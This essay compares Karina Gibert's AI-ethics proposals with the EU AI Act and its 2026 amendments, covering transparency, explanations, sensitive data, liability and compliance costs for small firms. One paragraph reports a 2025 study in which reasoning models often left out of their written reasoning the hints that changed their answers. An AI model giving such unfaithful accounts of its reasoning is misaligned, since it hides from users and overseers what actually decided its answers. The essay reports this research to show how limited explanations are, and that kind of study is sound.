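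Article 13 is the closest provision to Gibert's data certificate, and it improves on the certificate by requiring the provider's instructions to cover the system's performance for specific groups. The clinic in the example would find the 70% figure there. The instructions must also include relevant information about the training data. But both duties apply only "when appropriate", and the provider first decides when that is. The instructions also go to the deployer, such as a bank, rather than to the person affected, such as a loan applicant.

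Gibert wants tests to show that a system stays robust in unexpected situations, and Article 15 has much the same aim. The article sets no minimum score, so whether 94.3% is "appropriate" depends on the task.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Besides the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, it requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. The law firm CMS notes that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. These measures don't reveal what data a chatbot was trained on or why it gave a particular answer.

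Only Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only high-risk uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, and excludes critical infrastructure, so it leaves out most of Gibert's examples. It covers the bank loan but normally not the cancer scan, because that software is high-risk as a medical device and not through the list. It also doesn't cover her main example, the mayor choosing which street to pave, because that use isn't on the list. Safety systems for road traffic are on the list but are excluded as critical infrastructure.

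People may also be unable to rely on the right until December 2027, when the high-risk duties in these areas start to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for the right itself.

The certificate would still add to the Act's requirements. It could cover video-call software, which isn't normally high-risk and so isn't subject to Articles 10, 13 and 15. It would always be provided, not just "when appropriate". If Gibert means the comparison with food seriously, it would also be public. The closest public document under the Act is the summary of training content for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 template for that summary covers data sources, such as the main datasets and websites, but not which people the data represent.

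### Whether the explanations are true

A neural network's output doesn't include reasons, so engineers usually produce them afterwards. If a network refuses a loan, an engineer can change the applicant's details slightly, such as by raising the income or lowering the debts, and see which changes alter the result. If debt makes the biggest difference, the engineer cites debt as the reason. This explanation describes how the result changes for applicants with similar details, but not how the model calculated it. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, the engineer may cite income when the model was really using the postcode.

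Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, complains that people rarely discuss how far such methods can make a black box transparent, and calls the idea that transparency creates trust more an assumption than a finding. The second point does little to weaken Gibert's argument in Eines, which is about justifying decisions, not making people trust AI.

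Language models can write out their reasoning, but that doesn't solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, but the result shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

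How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. If the mayor's street is in the worst condition, that is a good reason to pave it, whatever the program calculated. But the loan applicant may want to know whether the bank discriminated, and a plausible but false reason could hide that. A model simple enough to read directly would serve her better, and Gibert's remark about less scalable methods points towards this solution. It is realistic for credit, where the data fit in a table, but much less so for finding tumours in images.

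EU law already gives people some right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 applies only where data protection rules don't already give that right. A mobile operator refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not sufficient. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The engineer's method above can produce that kind of explanation, provided it is accurate.

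### Sensitive data

Checking that an AI works for older Black women requires knowing which people in the data belong to that group. Ethnic origin and health are among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Gibert's demand for representative data is therefore in tension with her wish to collect less data. The risk of re-identification is also highest in the smallest groups.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as limited access and deletion afterwards. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted that paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a instead. When the Commission proposed the new article in November 2025, it wanted to extend the permission beyond high-risk systems. That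 would help address bias in products like video-call software, but it would also let more companies hold sensitive data.

A developer can check how accurate a model is for an ethnic group without collecting everyone's ethnicity. It can recruit a few hundred volunteers from that group for the test alone and keep their data out of the training set. With 400 volunteers, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a serious problem. This fits Gibert's "data economy" well, although she doesn't make the connection herself. The test wouldn't fix the model, which might still need more data from that group.

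### Who answers for the result

Gibert attributes the risks of AI to the people who create, manage and use it. The Act divides responsibility similarly, but between organisations. The provider is mostly responsible for creating the system, and the deployer for using it. Either can be responsible for management, depending on whether that means running the development team or running a hospital that bought the program.

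Gibert's word "malpractice" implies individual responsibility, like that of a doctor, who can lose the right to practise for it. But programmers in Spain can train models without belonging to her professional college, so the college can't stop careless programmers from working. The Act doesn't license engineers either, and its duties fall mainly on companies.

The tumour program shows how responsibility would be divided once the high-risk duties apply. If the provider never checked whether the data represented women, it has breached Article 10. If it knew about the 70% and left it out of the instructions, it has probably breached Article 13. If the instructions restrict the program to men and the hospital uses it on women anyway, the hospital is at fault. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must also tell people when high-risk AI plays a part in decisions about them, and inform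 workers before using it in the workplace.

A woman's tumour could go unnoticed even if everybody complies with the Act, with the provider disclosing the lower accuracy and the hospital following the instructions. The Act has no compensation scheme for her, so she would have to sue under ordinary liability law, where a black box makes it hard to prove what went wrong. *La inteligencia artificial explicable como fundamento para su gobernanza* (Parra Sepúlveda and Concha Machuca, 2025) connects explainability to civil liability, which gives Gibert's demand a purpose she doesn't mention. A new EU directive on product liability should help. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but it covers only products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

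Public bodies are often deployers too. In 2023 the Catalan government published a report by Gibert, Xavier Angerri and S. Garcia-Esteban on the diversity of AI in the Catalan public administration. In December 2024 the government's AI commission approved the *Marc de gestió de riscos d’intel·ligència artificial*, a framework for managing the risks of the administration's own AI. Castilla argues that governments are responsible for the AI they buy and shouldn't acquire systems that ignore the diversity of the people they serve. Gibert's certificate would be easiest to try in public procurement, because a government can ask for one in its next contract without waiting for the EU to change the law.

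## What regulation costs European companies

Gibert accepts that regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage. The fifth debate in her CIDOB article is whether companies that follow the EU's ethical recommendations lose an important advantage in a global AI market. She calls this one of the great challenges Europe has to solve if it wants to stay a leader and keep its companies solvent. She asks for "new formulas" to minimise the effect of regulation and ethical recommendations on competitiveness, especially for small companies, but doesn't suggest any.

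Gibert says regulation makes development more expensive, delays products' arrival on the market, and leaves innovation very limited. She adds that applications will probably be less accurate if developers can train them only on data that people agreed to share. She makes these claims in one sentence, without figures or examples. She published it in October 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties applied, so she was either predicting these effects or thinking of older laws.

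### Where the four costs come from

Regulation raises development costs because providers of high-risk systems have to check their data, document the system and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. But Gibert herself demands much of this work, including better samples and more testing, and her data certificate would be a further expense. She can't consistently want companies to save money by dropping the tests, though she could want to get rid of duplicated paperwork or the legal fees companies pay to find out which rules apply to them.

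The conformity assessment may delay a product's launch. For most systems in areas such as hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself, without waiting for an outside body. Tumour-detection software normally needs an outside assessment, but medical device law already required one before the AI Act.

The loss of accuracy comes mainly from data protection law. Companies don't always need consent, but where they do, the dataset can become unrepresentative as well as smaller. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, half of them from people over 65. If 80% of the younger patients agree to share their data but only 40% of the older ones do, the developer gets 6,000 records, and only a third come from older people. Gibert points out elsewhere in the article that AI doesn't always need massive data, and 6,000 well-chosen records might be enough, but here the patients' consent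 determines which records the developer gets.

Her claim about innovation is the vaguest. In the Spanish sentence, the condition about consent could apply to innovation as well as accuracy, which would make this claim also a complaint about data protection rather than the AI Act. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody records the products that companies decided not to develop.

### Why small firms pay more

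Some compliance costs are almost the same for companies of any size. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the European Commission's cost study, estimated that a new quality management system costs between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The setup cost alone is 10% to 17% of annual turnover for a company that turns over €2 million a year, and less than 0.1% for one that turns over €500 million.

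The contrast is even greater for the largest AI models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, even under a draft stricter than the rules the EU adopted. The Future Society used this result to argue for tougher rules on such models. The duties for these models differ from those for high-risk systems, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with CEPS's figures. But they suggest that companies with the most powerful AI can easily afford to comply.

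Small firms also have fewer people to handle compliance. In her interview with Ajuntament de Barcelona, Gibert said there aren't enough AI specialists to meet demand, and that Catalonia alone had 15,000 unfilled vacancies in 2023. A large company can hire a compliance team, but a start-up with five engineers probably has to move one of them off product work. If the start-up has only one product, a six-month delay may also use up its money.

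The consultancy Intellera (2022) took a position very close to Gibert's. It supported the Act as the only way to achieve trustworthy AI but warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple small firms.

Neither point applies to every small company. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the Act would not affect most of them, because it planned obligations only for high-risk uses, according to *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise. That was a little too optimistic, since the final law also sets some much lighter duties for other systems. Gibert doesn't distinguish between a small company that sells hiring software and one that uses a chatbot to draft its emails.

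### How reliable the estimates are

The Commission's study estimated that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's figures to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that this figure was too high, because a company pays the full cost only if it has no quality management system, and pays less for its next product. However, the top of CEPS's own range plus a year of maintenance comes to €401,400. The two think tanks therefore disagreed more about how many companies would pay the full cost than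 about the amount.

The Commission left quality management out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting quality management systems would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had them. That claim is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system anyway, but much less so for a new company selling hiring software. It is also hard to reconcile with Gibert's complaint that bad practice is widespread in the industry. If she is right, many developers will have to build quality systems from scratch, and the higher estimates are more realistic for them.

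Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's study, said the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by appliedAI and several national AI associations, a third thought their systems would count as high-risk. The start-ups may have misunderstood the draft law, but they may also be more likely than other companies to work in medicine or hiring.

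Newer figures from industry are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which gives an annual cost of €300,000 and mentions more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that want lighter rules. Many providers should pay less, because most high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products don't need third-party certification.

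These estimates are all forecasts, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 and nobody can yet measure the cost of complying. They support Gibert on small companies that develop high-risk AI without an existing quality system, since those companies could face very large costs, but they don't show that small companies in general will suffer.

### Delays and departures

There is less evidence that the Act delays products. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) writes that technology firms seem to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act, but he doesn't say how often. Other laws caused some of the best-known delays. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms. Meta postponed its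 AI assistant in Europe that year after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Both are very large American companies, so these cases are weak evidence of how regulation affects small European firms.

In the 2022 survey, half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. The start-ups were responding to a draft of the Act, and those considering a move would not necessarily make one.

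AI companies do leave Europe, but perhaps for reasons other than regulation. Clark Parsons, chief executive of the European Startup Network, said in Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024) that AI companies were leaving London and Paris for San Francisco "almost weekly". He attributed this to the greater supply of capital, early adopters, the concentration of talent and the better chances of selling the company or listing it on the stock market, rather than to regulation. London isn't in the EU, so the AI Act can hardly be the main reason companies leave London.

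### Artigas, Casanovas and Meyers

Carme Artigas led the Council's negotiations on the AI Act as Spain's AI minister. In November 2024 she called it an "absolute lie" that the Act is killing innovation, Science|Business reported, and she rejected the claim that it drives companies abroad. She thinks the United States promotes these claims to discourage investment in Europe and make European start-ups cheaper to buy. She sees the law as a way to give citizens enough certainty to adopt AI on a large scale.

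Artigas and Gibert disagree on the facts only if Gibert was describing the AI Act's effect when she called innovation "very limited". If she meant the effect of consent rules, they don't directly contradict each other, because a law can raise costs without killing innovation. But they do differ in emphasis, since Artigas attacks the people who complain about the costs and Gibert takes the complaint seriously.

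At the same event, Lucilla Sioli, who headed the Commission's AI Office, gave more specific reasons to expect low costs. She said that the Act affects very few companies, consists mainly of self-assessment, and mostly requires documentation that any serious data scientist would produce anyway. Gibert would probably agree that serious data scientists already produce it. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, is closer to her position. He agreed that American companies benefit from the story Artigas described, but found a "kernel of truth" in it and worried about real damage to parts of European AI.

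In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación* (Casanovas, 2025), Pompeu Casanovas, a researcher at the AI research institute IIIA-CSIC near Barcelona, starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's idea that the choice between regulation and innovation is false, but he has reservations. He writes that enthusiasm for regulation doesn't always have good effects, and that the EU is in no position to give lessons. He also sees a drawback in involving everyone in writing technical standards, because the companies that are already strong in the market benefit most. This supports Gibert's concern about small firms.

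Casanovas differs from Gibert mainly on values. Gibert lists limited innovation as a drawback of regulation, while Casanovas says innovation isn't always good, gives military AI as an example, and wants to ask who innovates, how and for what purpose. By his standard, a rule that stopped a harmful product would not be a regrettable limit on innovation. Gibert would presumably agree in the case of social credit, but her list doesn't separate good innovation from bad.

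Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, approves of the Act's risk-based approach and of standards that companies help write, and he expects only a small minority of uses to be high-risk. He worries more about unpredictability. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so an investor might fund a product that later becomes much more expensive to sell. National authorities may also interpret the law differently from one another, as they did with the GDPR.

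Gibert doesn't list uncertainty as a cost, though it could raise costs even for companies whose products never become high-risk. It also weakens one of the best arguments that regulation helps small firms. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, said in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* that Europe has one AI law for 450 million people while American states each write their own. A start-up benefits from this only if the authorities in Spain and Germany interpret the law the same way.

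Meyers and Gibert don't disagree much about the facts. He says other factors seem to matter much more than regulation for Europe's weak growth, and she never claims otherwise. But he argues that the real burden is what the law demands of AI systems, which less reporting won't remove. Those demands include the representative data and careful testing that Gibert wants to keep, so if he is right, her request is harder to meet.

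### What the Act offers small firms

The Act supports new products mainly through sandboxes, under Article 57. Each country must have at least one, and small firms normally take part for free. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith don't risk fines under the Act, but they are still liable for any harm they cause. A sandbox can also help with the consent problem Gibert raises. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if they are developing AI in the public interest, in areas such as health, and meet strict conditions.

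Article 62 gives small firms priority access to the sandboxes and tailored training, according to the European Commission's *Article 62*. They also pay lower fees for conformity assessments, according to INNOQ's *Article 62*. Article 99 caps their fines at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while larger companies face the higher of the two. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000 for a banned practice. This cap is fair, but it doesn't reduce costs for companies that obey the law.

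Suarez Puga calls the Act's support for innovation stunted. He argues that sandboxes use public money, may distort competition and leave every company with an unavoidable fixed cost. The last point is convincing for high-risk systems, since a company that leaves the sandbox still has to meet the Act's requirements. Sandboxes are also small; Spain selected only 12 AI systems for its 2025 trial.

The EU has since accepted part of Gibert's complaint. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU admitted that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, changed several measures for smaller companies, and extended some of those measures to "small mid-caps". Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes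 these as companies too big to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

| Measure | 2024 text | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes (Article 57) | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11) | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well |
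| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | Firms with fewer than ten employees | All independent small and medium-sized firms |
| AI training for staff (Article 4) | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Lower limit on fines (Article 99) | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well, except for banned practices |

Article 63 is the closest to what Gibert asked for, because quality management is the largest cost in CEPS's estimate. How much it saves depends on guidelines the Commission must write, and the amendment sets no deadline for them. The article also excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises. A start-up could lose the benefit if a larger company owned a quarter of it, although the rules make exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds.

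The changes to sandboxes are less helpful. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies in areas such as hiring will have four months to use it before their duties start. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for small firms. But it covers only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. Most start-ups build on someone else's model or train a small one for a single task, so they couldn't use it.

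In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) welcomed the proposal as a necessary correction and cited the Commission's forecast of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029. That figure covers the Commission's whole digital package, including data protection and cookies, so the savings from the AI rules should be much smaller.

The Act and the Omnibus reduce small firms' paperwork costs and give them more time to comply. They do less to reduce the cost of collecting good data and testing products properly. Gibert is unlikely to want the law to require less of that work, so small firms would need someone else to help pay for it.

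### Subsidised trials in Catalonia

Catalonia already does this for companies that want to try AI. CIDAI, the innovation centre that the Catalan AI strategy set up, offers small firms and start-ups technical advice and proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works). The strategy subsidises both. Gibert praised this in her 2025 interview with Ajuntament de Barcelona because it lets companies become more competitive at little risk, with no initial cost to the entrepreneur.

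The scheme, part of the 2020 strategy, mainly helps companies introduce AI into their own business, and she didn't present it as an answer to the cost of regulation. A food producer can use it to find out cheaply whether AI helps forecast demand, but such a company has few duties under the Act. A start-up that sells hiring software needs help with bias tests and quality management. The centre could offer that too, for example by paying for the first bias test and its documentation as part of a trial.

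At the end of the same interview, Gibert said that with good implementation of AI, Europe can protect people, improve the economy and advance ethically "all at the same time". She was answering a question about the future of organisations, so "implementation" probably means how they introduce AI, not how governments apply the Act.

This is compatible with what she wrote in 2024, because the costs and benefits can fall on different people. If a start-up spends €200,000 on better testing, patients and hospitals may gain far more than that, which leaves the economy as a whole better off. But the start-up may still go bankrupt if it can't raise its prices or find a subsidy. Gibert called this problem a great challenge in October 2024, but didn't mention it seven months later.
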